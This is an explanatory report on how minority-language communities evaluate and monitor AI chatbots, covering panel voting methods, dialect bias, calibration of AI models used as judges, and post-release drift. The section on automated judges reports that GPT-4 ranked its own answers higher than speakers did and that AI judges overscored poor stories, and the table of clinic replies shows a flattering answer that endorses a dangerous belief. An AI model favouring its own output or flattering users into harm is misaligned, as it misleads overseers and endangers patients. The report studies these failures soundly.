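A panel can be useful without estimating a percentage. If one nurse notices that the chatbot has confused two medicines, that finding is useful even if nobody knows what share of the community would have noticed.

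### Four ways to combine judgements

Suppose the 14 people who accept the system all speak the coastal dialect, and the six who reject it speak the inland one. The council could average the votes, count each group separately, ask everyone to talk it over, or give the inland speakers a veto.

Averaging gives 70% approval, which passes any ordinary threshold. Relying on that average would mean releasing a system that every inland speaker on the panel rejected, and the published figure would not show their rejection. Averaging works well when judges differ through random errors, because the errors partly cancel out.

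The separate scores are 14 out of 14 on the coast and 0 out of 6 inland. Even with so few people, the intervals (78% to 100%, and 0% to 39%) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Te Taumata reports error rates for different groups of Māori speakers for a similar reason. But the groups quickly become too small if the council also divides people by age and religion. Scores for small groups can also identify people. In a village where everyone knows who sat on the panel, the score from "inland women over 60" may be one woman's opinion. Someone also has to choose the groups, preferably before the results are in, because almost any set of votes will show a split somewhere.

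Deliberation is slow, but it could reveal that the inland speakers object to a single verb ending, which the developer can fix in a week. In the African study's focus groups, judges could revise their views and catch details they had missed when working alone. But a dissenter may give in out of deference or to end the meeting, so the council should collect private verdicts before and after the discussion. If all six inland speakers accept the system during the discussion but still reject it in their private verdicts, there was no real agreement.

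A veto protects people whom the majority can easily outvote. It makes most sense when a mistake would mainly hurt them, such as a medical chatbot that misunderstands inland speech. But somebody has to decide who is most affected, and many groups can plausibly claim to be. A veto can also deprive coastal speakers of a system that works for them. The council could limit this harm by letting inland speakers block release only in their own villages, with written reasons and a date for reconsidering.

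The council could combine these methods by averaging out random slips, publishing the dialect scores and holding a discussion to find out why they differ. It would then need a veto or a formal decision only if the two sides still disagreed, and it may not have a clear mandate to make that decision.

### When validation favours one variety

Even a well-run vote can strengthen a variety of the language that already has prestige. In the Basque evaluation, HiTZ instructed every chatbot to answer in standard, formal Basque, a common written form that the Basque language academy has promoted since the 1960s. This made the comparison more uniform, but it also meant that the vote couldn't show which chatbot was best at answering in the user's own dialect.

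There were probably large weaknesses to find. *Lost in Variation?* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2025) tested whether language models could tell how two sentences were related, and found that they did worse on Basque dialects than on the standard. Some types of model had particular trouble with Western Basque, one of the dialects furthest from the standard. *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2026) found a similar weakness in reasoning about everyday physical situations.

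The bias can also feed back into later systems. HiTZ published its participants' preferences so that developers could use them for training. If educated voters mark down regional words, a chatbot trained on their votes will avoid those words. Learners who practise with the chatbot will see the words less often, and may consider them mistakes when they become validators.

No one has shown that this has happened to a minority language. Chang proposes a similar cycle for Hakka but has no data on it, and relies partly on research into other languages and tasks. One study that Chang cites examined more than 880,000 texts and found that rewriting with AI preserved the content but made the writing less varied and left fewer clues to the writer's identity. Chang also warns that evaluation may favour officially recognised experts, dominant varieties and people with better access to technology.

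A standard can be useful. It makes textbooks easier to share, and many people want formal language in a letter to the council. Chang distinguishes standardisation that users ask for from standardisation that a system imposes on them. Te Hiku also favours one kind of speech, that of its elders, but it does so openly and measures how this disadvantages other speakers.

Evaluators can at least show such drawbacks. *BERnaT* (2025), for example, divides Basque tests into standard and diverse subsets and scores models on each. A rating form can also help by offering "correct, but people here don't say it" as well as "wrong". Otherwise, a judge from the majority dialect may have to call a neighbour's word a mistake in order to reject it for local use.

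## Whether AI models can stand in for speakers as judges

A project that can't find enough speakers can use an AI model as a judge. The judge is usually an ordinary chatbot given a prompt with the question, the answer to be judged, the criteria and a scale. It returns a score, often with a reason. It can also compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one or declare a tie. A program repeats this for every answer, then averages the scores or turns the choices into a ranking.

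The main attraction of using AI models as judges is that it saves speakers' time. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) compared 30 chatbots in ten Indian languages. Speakers made about 90,000 judgements at roughly five minutes each. That comes to some 7,600 hours, which Hindi speakers could supply but a community of forty speakers could not.

According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), researchers found in 2023 that GPT-4 matched people's verdicts on English answers more than 80% of the time. The survey covers 33 papers that used automated judges in multilingual settings, but none included an Indigenous language of the Americas or a Pacific Island language, so they provide no evidence about Cree, Yugtun or Māori.

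### Order, level and faults

Suppose speakers score three answers 20, 30 and 40 out of 100. One automated judge scores them 60, 70 and 80, which is the right order, but every score is 40 points too high. Another scores them 40, 30 and 20, which gives the right average but the wrong order. Either judge could also have missed the reason for the speakers' low marks, such as a rude form of address.

How much each failure matters depends on what the project uses the judge for. To choose between two versions of a chatbot, the project needs a judge that ranks them correctly. To apply a pass mark, it needs scores that are not generally too high or too low, and to repair the chatbot, it needs a judge that identifies the faults.

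Researchers usually check the order with a correlation, which is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they move in exactly opposite directions. They check the level by subtracting the speakers' average score from the judge's, which gives the judge's bias. Checking for faults takes more work, because someone has to compare the judge's objections with the speakers'.

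### Ranking answers and ranking chatbots

In Samiksha's pilot, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M scored health answers that speakers also scored. Hamna and colleagues found that each model's scores correlated at only about 0.13 with the speakers' scores and at about 0.40 with the other model's. Both models gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while the speakers used more of the scale.

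Even so, the automated judges' average ratings put the three chatbots in broadly the same order as the speakers' did. This is possible because averaging over hundreds of answers cancels out much of the random disagreement about individual ones. The match is weak evidence, though, because a judge guessing at random would put three chatbots in the right order one time in six. In side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4o favoured Sarvam-M's answers overall, while the speakers favoured Qwen3's.

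Watts and colleagues ran a harder test, with 12 to 20 chatbots in each language and GPT-4 as the judge. In rankings based on side-by-side comparisons, GPT-4 and the speakers put about 88% of pairs of chatbots in the same order (an average Kendall correlation of 0.76). In Bengali rankings based on scores, they agreed on the order of about 72% of pairs.

GPT-4 did less well on individual answers, especially on questions about local culture, such as why girls' parents in Telugu tradition pay for the birth of the first child. The table gives kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all verdicts are identical.

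| Task | Speakers with each other | GPT-4 with speakers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picking the better answer, health and finance | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Picking the better answer, culture | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Scoring one answer, health and finance | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Scoring one answer, culture | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-4 was almost as good as another speaker at picking the better of two answers about health or money. When it scored single answers about culture, its agreement with speakers was only half as high as speakers' agreement with each other. A community deciding whether to release a tool usually needs judgements of single answers.

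Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*. Four Basque speakers and GPT-5 compared two models' answers to 199 questions about pictures. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.33 between GPT-5 and the speakers and 0.43 among the speakers. Here, a kappa of 0.33 corresponds to GPT-5 and the speakers giving the same verdict roughly 55% of the time, compared with about 34% expected by chance.

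Much of the disagreement was probably about ties. The speakers declared a tie on 54% of questions and GPT-5 on 37%, even though its prompt explicitly allowed them. Both still found the two models about equally good. Arana and colleagues consider the method promising for larger Basque evaluations but would not yet use it without people.

### The same average for every community

In the African study of stories about diabetes, five AI models (GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6, Gemma-4-31B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5) scored each story on the same 0 to 100 scale as the community's judges. Ochieng and colleagues ran each model three times per story and averaged the results. The last column of the table adds GPT-5.5's published bias to the speakers' average.

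| Community | Correlation with speakers (five models) | Speakers' average score | GPT-5.5's average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Luo | 0.82 to 0.89 | 65.6 | about 62 |
| Hausa | 0.67 to 0.80 | 57.4 | about 60 |
| Kikuyu | 0.50 to 0.64 | 76.2 | about 61 |
| Xichangana | 0.39 to 0.51 | 24.5 | about 61 |
| Xhosa | 0.26 to 0.40 | 62.8 | about 63 |

The Luo correlations are excellent, but for Xhosa no model had a statistically significant correlation after correction for multiple comparisons. A developer who tested only on Luo stories might have missed this problem. The Xhosa scores came from just two people, so some of the mismatch could be noise in their ratings. Even with that noise, a perfect judge could reach a correlation of about 0.88, the square root of the pair's reliability of 0.77.

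GPT-5.5's averages all fall between 60 and 63, while the speakers' averages range from 24.5 to 76.2. Kimi's averages are almost as close together. Even if communities use the scale differently, that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 50 points between them. GPT-5.5 seems to have given the typical story about 61, whichever community it was about. If so, its bias on Xhosa stories was zero only because the Xhosa speakers' average happened to be close to its usual score.

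Xichangana speakers gave the Xichangana stories an average score of 24.5. The five models scored the same stories 36 to 45 points higher, with averages from just over 60 to nearly 70. A health agency that used any of these models with a pass mark of 60 would have released the whole set. Kimi would also have ranked the Xichangana stories above the Kikuyu ones, which had the highest average among speakers.

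The models' grasp of the language is unlikely to be the main problem, because the Xichangana stories were in Portuguese, which has plenty of training text. Mozambican judges objected to things like typically Brazilian grammar and a patient wearing a hat in hospital. A model trained mostly on Brazilian Portuguese may well accept that grammar. All the other stories were in English, so the study can't show how well these models would judge a story written in Hausa or Xhosa.

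### Faults that automated judges miss

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (Arabov and Khaybullina, November 2026) compared AI judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a low-resource language. Three speakers scored 100 machine-written texts from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence and correct use of Bashkir, and three small open models (pollux-judge-7b, M-Prometheus-7B and saiga_llama3_8b) scored the same texts. The correlation between the models' scores and the speakers' was 0.46 for grammar, 0.33 for coherence and 0.16 for correct use of Bashkir. The last of these could be due to chance.

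With 100 texts, the true figure for correctness could be anywhere from about zero to 0.35, so the judges may have detected some real differences. They still got the ranking badly wrong. The basic version of GPT-2 had their highest average for correct Bashkir but came fifth out of six among the speakers. YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, the speakers' clear favourite, scored slightly below it with the automated judges. A community that used these judges to choose a writing aid for schools could have chosen one of the models that speakers rated worst.

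The automated judges' averages for the models also ranged only from 1.89 to 2.89, while the speakers' averages ranged from 1.16 to 3.82. Arabov and Khaybullina attribute the poor result on correctness to the judges' training, which was mostly in Russian and English. Judges of this size are far weaker than the best current models, so the study is mainly a warning to projects that can afford to run only small models.

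Larger models also miss faults. In the Indian comparison, when speakers found made-up information in both answers, they still picked a winner 53% of the time, while GPT-4 picked one 87% of the time. Watts and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 was more likely than the speakers to be misled by a confidently stated falsehood, and was worse at spotting grammar mistakes in Indian languages.

Ochieng and colleagues checked whether automated judges and speakers marked the same passages in the stories. They used the F1 score, which is 1 if both mark exactly the same passages and 0 if they have none in common. Agreement between automated judges and speakers was 0.09 for exact matches and 0.22 when partial overlaps counted. Pairs of speakers averaged 0.42. This comparison covered only details that speakers thought fitted the community, so it doesn't show how often a model would notice a fault. But a judge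 that gives a story the right score and marks different passages from speakers is little help to a developer who wants to know what to keep.

The survey recommends using older automatic measures such as chrF alongside automated judges wherever reference texts exist. These measures are crude, but they can catch an answer in the wrong variety of the language, which a model that is weak in the language might accept.

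### Why more AI judges don't settle the matter

Running several AI models and trusting the scores they agree on removes some random error, but the models can share a mistake. In Samiksha, the two automated judges agreed with each other much more than with the speakers. All five models in the African study scored the Xichangana stories too high, so a vote among them would have passed the stories unanimously.

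Agreement between repeated runs of the same model also doesn't show that the model agrees with speakers. When Ochieng and colleagues repeated their test of which passages a model marks, F1 averaged 0.78 between runs, compared with 0.42 between pairs of speakers. Yet the model mostly marked different passages from the speakers.

An AI model may also favour its own writing. GPT-4 ranked itself 1.4 places higher on average than the speakers did, the largest rise among the 11 models Watts and colleagues checked. When Sarvam-M judged answers for Samiksha, however, it gave its highest win rate to a rival. The risk is greatest for small languages, since a project may have only one or two models that can write the language, and one of them may end up grading its own writing.

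### Calibrating an automated judge

To calibrate an automated judge, a project compares its scores with those of speakers and then limits its use to tasks it has shown it can do. Ochieng and colleagues recommend doing this separately for each community. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Collect speakers' scores. Choose answers like the ones the system will really produce, including good and bad ones, and have at least three speakers score each answer alone. For 100 answers at five minutes each, this takes 25 hours.
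2. Run the automated judge on the same answers, and record the exact model version and prompt.
3. Calculate the correlation and the bias for each language, dialect and criterion. Compare the correlation with how well one speaker's scores predict the other speakers' scores.
4. Plant some faults. Speakers take 20 good answers and add one mistake to each, such as a disrespectful form of address, and the project counts how often the judge's score falls.
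5. Decide what the judge may do. The community might let it check grammar but not respect. People should see every answer that scores near the pass mark, gets different scores in repeated runs or concerns a sensitive subject. They should also see a random sample of the rest, because a judge can be consistent and wrong.
6. Repeat the calibration whenever the judge model, the prompt, the chatbot or the subject changes.

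Many researchers stop before the third step. Eight of the 33 papers in the survey didn't check their automated judge against people or known correct answers. Three of those eight used the judge on low-resource languages. Another paper describes a judge for five languages but compares it with human ratings only in English.

Measuring an automated judge's bias once and subtracting it from every score is reliable only for the range of quality that speakers scored. For the Xichangana stories, subtracting 40 points would bring the judge's average close to the speakers'. But those stories were nearly all bad, so they can't show how the judge treats good ones. Suppose a better model wrote a story that speakers would give 85. The judge couldn't overscore it by 40 points, because the scale stops at 100. If the judge gave it 90, the corrected score would be 50, and an excellent story would fail the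 pass mark of 60.

Small samples also make the measured agreement uncertain. If an AI judge's scores correlate at 0.5 with the speakers' on 40 answers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.7. With 100 answers, the range is about 0.3 to 0.6. The community should therefore decide before the test what correlation would be good enough, and check whether the lower end of the range meets that standard.

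Calibrating an automated judge may save no work in a one-off evaluation. If a council has 150 answers to judge and needs 100 of them for calibration, its speakers might as well score the other 50. An automated judge becomes worthwhile when a developer releases a new version every month or a chatbot produces thousands of answers a week. The project can then reuse the speakers' scores many times, provided it keeps them out of any model's training data.

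A council may also object to sending material to a company's servers, especially anything about ceremonies or the dead. It can avoid this by running an open model on its own computer. An open model would not necessarily have judged worse in the African study, where the larger Qwen model had the highest correlation with speakers for both Hausa and Kikuyu, ahead of GPT-5.5.

### Will newer models close the gap?

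Newer models may do better than those in the Indian study, which used GPT-4, and the Bashkir study, which used models with only seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-5's result in Basque is also encouraging, since Basque has far less text online than English or Spanish.

The African study is harder to dismiss because its judges were 2026 models, although GPT-5.5 already has successors. Qwen-3.5-9B, the smallest of the five, had higher correlations with speakers than GPT-5.5 for Hausa, Xhosa and Kikuyu, so more capable models were not reliably better judges. The survey also cites a 2025 study by Fu and Liu, who tested automated judges in 25 languages and found that neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved the judges' consistency. Later models may differ.

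Giving an automated judge examples from the community could help more than waiting for a better model. Ochieng and colleagues left out such examples to see how general-purpose judges would perform, and suggest trying them in future work. Twenty stories with speakers' scores and reasons might be enough to teach a model that Xichangana readers notice Brazilian Portuguese. Nobody has shown yet how much this would reduce the bias. Examples also can't supply knowledge that a community chooses not to write down.

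Better prediction also doesn't settle who has the authority to judge. An automated judge that matched a panel perfectly would still be predicting its members' answers from what they said during calibration. It would repeat their old opinions after they had changed their minds, and it would leave out anyone who had never been on the panel. A language council could still delegate the screening of routine answers to it, but the council would need to make that choice itself and be able to reverse it.

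## When a released system departs from community norms

In the invented clinic audit, the language council approves one version of a chatbot on one day. A year later, the vendor may have changed the model, or the community may have changed its mind. Divergence is a gap between what a system does and what the community's norms require. Such a gap can exist at release or develop later, after the judges have finished their evaluation.

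| Cause of divergence | Example |
| --- | --- |
| A model update | The new version no longer understands inland words that the old one understood |
| Polluted training data | A translator learns from bad machine translations |
| Pressure towards a standard variety | The system works only for people who give up their dialect |
| A change in the community's norms | The council adopts a new word, and the chatbot keeps using the old one |
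| A conflict with another duty | Many people in the community hold a dangerous belief about medicine |

### Updates that break what used to work

Te Hiku's specialists caught the *haka mua* fault because they read the transcripts before release. A clinic that rents its chatbot from a vendor has less protection, because the vendor can replace the underlying model without telling anyone who speaks the language.

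An average score is a poor way to detect new errors. Suppose a council has 200 test cases, and the old version handles 170 of them while the new one handles 178. The update may have fixed 20 cases and broken 12. If all 12 involve inland words, the system now fails inland speakers on words it used to handle, even though the score rose. The council would notice only by comparing the two versions case by case.

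*Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar practice for speech recognition at FarmerChat, a farming chatbot with about 15,000 users in India and three African countries. The FarmerChat team keeps correct transcripts of recordings from its own users and runs newly released recognisers on those recordings. Besides word error rate, the team uses a score that penalises mistakes in farming terms such as crops, pests and units, which make up about 20% of the words farmers use. A recogniser that turns *masoor* (red lentil) into "mushroom" makes only one error, but the farmer may get advice about the wrong crop.

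The team found large differences between recognisers and now picks the best one for each language. Its test measures only accuracy. Testing whether a new version is still polite would require judgements from speakers, which few services have collected.

### Greenlandic Wikipedia

Many people suspect that small Wikipedia editions and translation programs make each other worse, in a cycle with four steps:

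1. Someone who doesn't know the language posts machine-translated articles.
2. Developers collect those articles as training data, because little other text exists.
3. The next translation program learns the mistakes.
4. People use that program to write more articles.

The best-known example is the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia, which Wikimedia's Language Committee decided to close in September 2025. According to the committee's statement, *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, the language has roughly 60,000 speakers, but only one or two Greenlandic users had contributed in two decades. Most articles were short or unintelligible. Contributors had at first used experimental Greenlandic translation programs and more recently tools like Google Translate, and the output was often nonsense. The only active administrator, who had academic expertise in Greenlandic, had to find and delete these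 pages.

The statement documents bad machine-made pages (step 1) and more of them from newer tools (part of step 4), but it doesn't mention AI training. Step 2 is likely, since developers have long used Wikipedia as training data. Step 3 is an inference. The experimental programs already produced nonsense, presumably before there were many machine-made pages to learn from, and a shortage of good Greenlandic text would be enough to explain that.

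Researchers could test step 3 by training two translation programs that differ only in whether they learn from the machine-made pages, then asking Greenlandic speakers to judge both. The nearest evidence is a more general 2024 experiment, cited by Chang, in which language models trained repeatedly on machine-written text produced less and less varied vocabulary, grammar and meaning. That makes the cycle plausible, but it doesn't show how much damage a few hundred bad Greenlandic pages did.

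Other editions have similar pages. In September 2025 Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* that volunteers working on four African-language editions believed 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. For the Inuktitut edition, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text. These estimates don't measure how such text affects translation programs.

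People of all ages use Greenlandic every day, but the Wikipedia edition lacked Greenlanders who wanted to write it. The statement mentions a seemingly negative attitude to the project in Greenland. The closure removed a source of bad text and also a place where people could have published in Greenlandic. Greenland has an official language secretariat that sets spelling and approves new words, but the decision to close the edition was Wikimedia's.

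The committee moved what was left to the Incubator, a site where volunteers develop possible new editions. An edition can leave the Incubator if speakers turn up. The Nawat edition, in a language spoken mainly in El Salvador, spent 16 years there and was dormant for many of them. Global Voices' *Nawat language now has its own Wikipedia* (2026) reports that a group revived it by organising speakers and teaching them technical skills, and it became an official edition in January 2026.

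On Wikipedia editions with more volunteers, editors can act against faulty AI translations. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes how editors dealt with the Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit that pays people to translate articles with AI. One editor, Ilyas Lebleu, checked the first few translations on a list and found swapped sources and unsourced sentences. The editors then adopted a rule that if one of the association's translators receives four warnings within six months for content that fails verification, the next failure leads to a block. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it.

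A job advertisement from the association mentioned 5 to 20 articles a week, though its founder says there is no quota. If checking an article properly takes an hour, a volunteer could spend 20 hours a week checking the work of one fast translator. A large edition can share that work among many people, but the Greenlandic edition had a single administrator.

### Pressure towards a standard variety

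Around 80% of First Nations people in Australia speak Australian Aboriginal English, which differs from mainstream English in pronunciation, grammar and vocabulary. Its varieties range from close to mainstream English to mostly unintelligible to outsiders. Google and the University of Western Australia are working on speech recognition for it. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes the project in detail.

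According to earlier research, when a speech recogniser fails, mainstream speakers may blame the machine, but speakers of stigmatised varieties may blame themselves and become self-conscious about how they talk. Many switch to the majority variety when they use a device. Speakers who blame their own English have no reason to report a fault in the recogniser.

A recogniser can also push people towards standard spelling even when it recognises every word correctly. Some Aboriginal people deliberately write *Blak* instead of *Black*. The two sound the same, so the recogniser prints whichever spelling the developer chose as the default. Hutchinson and colleagues consider standard spelling useful when the transcript is a command for a computer. In a message to a cousin, it doesn't serve that purpose and removes something the speaker may have wanted to express.

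The same problem affects testing. *Gadigal* and *Cadigal* are both accepted spellings for the people whose country includes part of Sydney, but word error rate counts one as a mistake if the reference has the other. Character error rate penalises the difference only lightly, but it penalises a recogniser just as lightly for writing *Kukatj* instead of *Kukatja*, although these are unrelated languages from places thousands of kilometres apart. The team therefore plans to list the spellings the community accepts and count any of them as correct. It will also interview Aboriginal people about how much an exact match matters to them.

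Google funded the project, set its goal and will own the resulting models. The university keeps the recordings. All the research assistants doing fieldwork are First Nations people, and the project consults an Indigenous advisory committee every quarter. Hutchinson and colleagues acknowledge that Google's choice of goal limited the community's self-determination. Their paper is about design and reports no test results, so it offers no evidence on whether speakers will feel freer to use their own variety.

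Developers sometimes openly ask users to write in the standard language. VetBot, a small Indian service that advises farmers about sick animals, didn't recognise some dialect words used by farmers in Tamil Nadu, including several for "fever". The developers added these words to the chatbot's instructions, but the list kept growing, and they eventually asked farmers to use "standard Tamil". FarmerChat had more money and tried a better approach with Bhojpuri speakers in Bihar. Its team worked with them on a glossary that converts common Bhojpuri words into Hindi, which the models handle well. Farmers can use their own words, although the chatbot still works in Hindi.

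Cunningham and colleagues describe such choices as language policy, even when no one thinks of them that way. Examples include a cleaning rule that deletes polite forms as noise and a voice assistant that replies in English whenever it doesn't recognise a variety.

People may also stop using the minority language for certain tasks. Chang suggests that Hakka speakers could gradually switch to Mandarin because AI tools work better in it, without valuing Hakka any less. Hakka was declining long before chatbots existed. Surveys in Taiwan between 2004 and 2016 linked its loss to television, migration away from Hakka-speaking areas and marriage outside the group. AI might add to these pressures, but nobody has measured whether it does.

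Chang proposes to begin with texts by speakers of several Hakka varieties. Researchers would ask AI models to rewrite the texts, specify each time whether they want standard language, and count how many local features survive. Other studies would follow speakers over time to see which language they use for which task. Multilingual people switch languages for many reasons, so switching would count as harm only when someone wanted to keep using Hakka but couldn't complete the task in it.

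### How bad service hides itself

A system's failure rate and the number of failures reported can both fall when speakers it serves badly give up on it and stop correcting it. Suppose a clinic's chatbot has 900 coastal and 100 inland users, who each make ten requests a month. It fails on 10% of coastal requests and 40% of inland ones, and users report one failure in twenty. If half of the inland speakers then give up, the overall failure rate falls from 13% to about 11.6% and monthly reports fall from 65 to 55, even though the chatbot still fails on 40% of inland requests.

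| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coastal failures | 900 of 9,000 | 900 of 9,000 |
| Inland failures | 400 of 1,000 | 200 of 500 |
| Overall failure rate | 13% | 11.6% |
| Coastal reports | 45 | 45 |
| Inland reports | 20 | 10 |

The chatbot hasn't changed, but its failure rate and the number of complaints have both fallen. Inland speakers' share of the corrections has dropped from 31% to 18%. If the developer trains the next version on those corrections, it will probably improve more for coastal speakers than for inland speakers, and more inland speakers may stop using the chatbot.

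The clinic might not see a drop in total conversations, because some of the 50 may keep using the chatbot, but in the national language. To detect the change, the clinic would have to count conversations by language and, if it can, by dialect.

If the clinic phones the people who left, how it asks matters. Hutchinson and colleagues note that many Indigenous people in Australia find direct questions awkward or offensive, and that some say yes to outsiders without fully understanding the question. A caller who asks whether the chatbot is working well might get 50 people saying yes out of politeness. Researchers there have had more success with yarning, an Indigenous form of conversation and storytelling without a fixed list of questions. For the clinic, a relaxed chat with a receptionist from the inland villages would probably reveal more than a survey.

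### When the community changes its mind

A system can depart from community norms without changing, because the norms themselves can change. If the council replaces a borrowed word for diabetes with a new one built from the language's own roots, a chatbot that still uses the borrowed word becomes out of date.

In this case, the old test cases add to the problem because they still count the borrowed word as correct. Every verdict should therefore carry a date, and the council should review old verdicts from time to time. For the same reason, Hutchinson and colleagues treat their transcription guidelines as a living document and add to them as new kinds of examples come up.

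Official decisions can also differ from everyday speech. If most patients have never heard the new word for diabetes, a chatbot that uses only that word follows the official decision but is useless to them. It could give both words for a year or two. Chang similarly argues that speakers of a living language invent things, so an evaluation shouldn't treat authenticity as a fixed list of features. A panel made up entirely of elders might mark young people's inventions as errors, while a panel of students might mark the elders' words as obsolete.

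### A belief that contradicts the evidence

A baby with diarrhoea loses water and salts and can die of dehydration, so health workers tell parents to keep breastfeeding and to give oral rehydration solution, a mixture of clean water, sugar and salts. In many countries people believe the baby should drink less, since whatever goes in seems to come straight out, but giving less fluid is dangerous.

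In a hypothetical case, most of the clinic's patients hold this belief. A young mother writes that her mother-in-law has told her to give the baby nothing until tomorrow, and asks if she can start again in the morning. A nurse judges the content of four possible replies, and the community's judges consider their wording.

| Reply | Content | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Praises the mother-in-law's experience and agrees that the baby should wait | Dangerous | Respectful |
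| Calls the advice an ignorant superstition and tells the mother to give fluids | Correct | Insulting |
| Explains that families have different customs and that some prefer to wait | Dangerous | Respectful |
| Recognises that the mother-in-law wants to protect the baby, says that the baby needs to drink now, and explains how much to give and when to come to the clinic | Correct | Respectful |

Only the last reply passes. If the clinic averaged the two verdicts, the first three replies would get the same score, although two of them could kill a child. The fault in the reply about different customs is the easiest to miss, because the reply sounds tactful and contains no false statement about medicine.

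A reply can also be so gentle that people miss its message. The clinic could show the reply to a few speakers and ask what they would do next. If some of them would still wait until morning, the reply needs rewriting, even if the judges liked it.

The community has considerable authority over wording, including how a chatbot should refer to a mother-in-law, whether it should name an illness directly, and whether a male voice should answer questions about childbirth. In this case there may also be a norm that a young wife doesn't contradict her husband's mother. The chatbot can respect that by offering a sentence the wife could pass on, such as "The nurse has asked for the baby to drink." But a community panel can't decide medical facts, such as whether babies become dehydrated.

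The opposite risk is that a clinic calls every custom it dislikes a medical matter. To prevent this, the clinic should state which sentence it insists on, give its evidence, and leave everything else to the judges. If the judges still object to that sentence, the clinic should record their objection next to its decision.

### Members who don't share the norm

The young mother may have written because she doubted the advice. A chatbot that assumes she shares her neighbours' belief would be treating her as an example of her culture rather than as a person with her own views.

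A small panel can easily overlook people who disagree with the majority. If 80% of the community holds a belief and the council picks six judges at random, there is about a 26% chance that all six will hold it (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). If only one judge disagrees, the other five can outvote that judge.

The problem is worse for questions that people ask in private. Suppose an unmarried woman asks the chatbot about contraception in a community where most people disapprove of sex before marriage. Most of the judges might prefer the chatbot to refuse or lecture her. But the clinic owes her medical information and confidentiality whatever her neighbours think, and she would get both from its nurse. The council could reasonably ask the clinic not to put up posters about contraception, but it has a much weaker claim to decide what the clinic tells a patient who asks.

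The clinic should therefore say before the audit begins which duties are not open to a vote. For example, Indian law prohibits revealing a baby's sex during pregnancy, so ASHABot, a chatbot for community health workers in India, rejects questions about doing so, regardless of what families want.

Governments can also impose norms that users may not share. An expert who worked on FarmerChat told Varuvel Dennison and colleagues that the state government of Andhra Pradesh wants only natural farming and doesn't want to promote chemicals. In that state, the chatbot uses only the government's documents. A farmer there who wants to spray a crop with chemicals may find its advice less suitable than the general advice FarmerChat gives elsewhere.

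### Eight services in seven countries

FarmerChat, VetBot and ASHABot are three of the eight services in this study. In mid-2025, the researchers interviewed 17 of the developers and subject experts behind them, but no users, so the study describes cultural fit from the builders' side. Two of the four researchers had worked on three of the services, though neither was interviewed.

| Service | Users | How people checked or adapted it |
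| --- | --- | --- |
| PROMPTS: text messages for mothers in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria | About 350,000 women | Staff answer medical and urgent questions |
| FarmerChat: farming advice in Ethiopia, India, Kenya and Nigeria | About 15,000 farmers | Experts build regional glossaries and sets of documents |
| ASHABot: support for health workers in India | About 5,000 health workers | Local experts answer what the chatbot can't |
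| ReadAI: reading tests in India and Colombia | About 5,000 children | Assessors can override the result |
| CataractBot: advice before and after eye surgery in India | About 2,000 patients | Doctors review every message |
| Shiksha Copilot: lesson plans in India | About 1,100 teachers | Teachers correct the plans and adapt them to their pupils |
| VetBot: advice on sick animals in India | Under 500 | Volunteers pass on users' complaints |
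| LegalTranslateAI: court judgments in India and Bangladesh | About 120,000 judgments | Translators revise the drafts, and judges approve them |

All eight teams analysed their logs, collected feedback and made many practical changes to their systems. When Shiksha Copilot offered Caesar salad as an example in a lesson on nutrition, the developers told the model to use Indian dishes. Experts then divided the state of Karnataka into three regions by dialect, food and climate. The lesson plans include examples for several regions, and teachers choose the ones that suit their pupils. VetBot's users complained that its first speech program sounded like the "foreign Tamil" of BBC radio, and the developers switched to a paid one.

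The teams systematically checked for inaccurate and openly risky answers. But Varuvel Dennison and colleagues found that the teams did not examine bias related to culture, caste or identity, because they lacked time and money. A teacher would notice a Caesar salad in an answer right away, but would take longer to notice that a chatbot gave more patient explanations to people with upper-caste surnames.

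Checking also takes more work than people expect. For each state, teachers had to review about 800 lesson plans in each of six grades, or about 4,800 in total, and they have to start again whenever the curriculum changes. ASHABot forwarded questions it couldn't answer to local experts, who had their own jobs and often replied after the patient had left. CataractBot's doctors were slow too, but they had already been answering patients on WhatsApp, and the patients expected to wait.

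### A monitoring plan for the clinic

The clinic from the invented audit could monitor its chatbot with five measures.

**Fixed cases.** The council keeps 100 cases. Sixty come from the audit, 30 come from faults patients have reported since, and 10 involve conflicts like the one about the baby. For each case, the council records a good answer, a bad one, the judges' reasons and the date. The chatbot will word its answer differently every time, so the reasons matter more than the good answer's exact wording. The contract bars the vendor from training on the cases, and the council replaces a few each year in case they leak.

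The clinic reruns all 100 cases whenever the vendor announces an update. At five minutes per answer, that takes a judge a little over eight hours. Vendors don't announce every change, so the clinic also reruns 25 cases each month, which adds 25 hours a year. If two or more of those 25 fail after passing before, it reruns the rest.

**A threshold for human review.** One dangerous medical answer, or one disclosure of restricted knowledge, brings in the whole panel that day. For other serious faults, the council sets the threshold at eight failures out of 100. If the chatbot normally fails 4% of such cases, a full rerun will reach eight by chance about 5% of the time. If an update raises the failure rate to 10%, a rerun will reach eight about 79% of the time. A threshold of five would catch 98% of such updates, but more than a third of ordinary reruns would set off a false alarm. (These figures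 assume that the failures are independent, which is only roughly true.)

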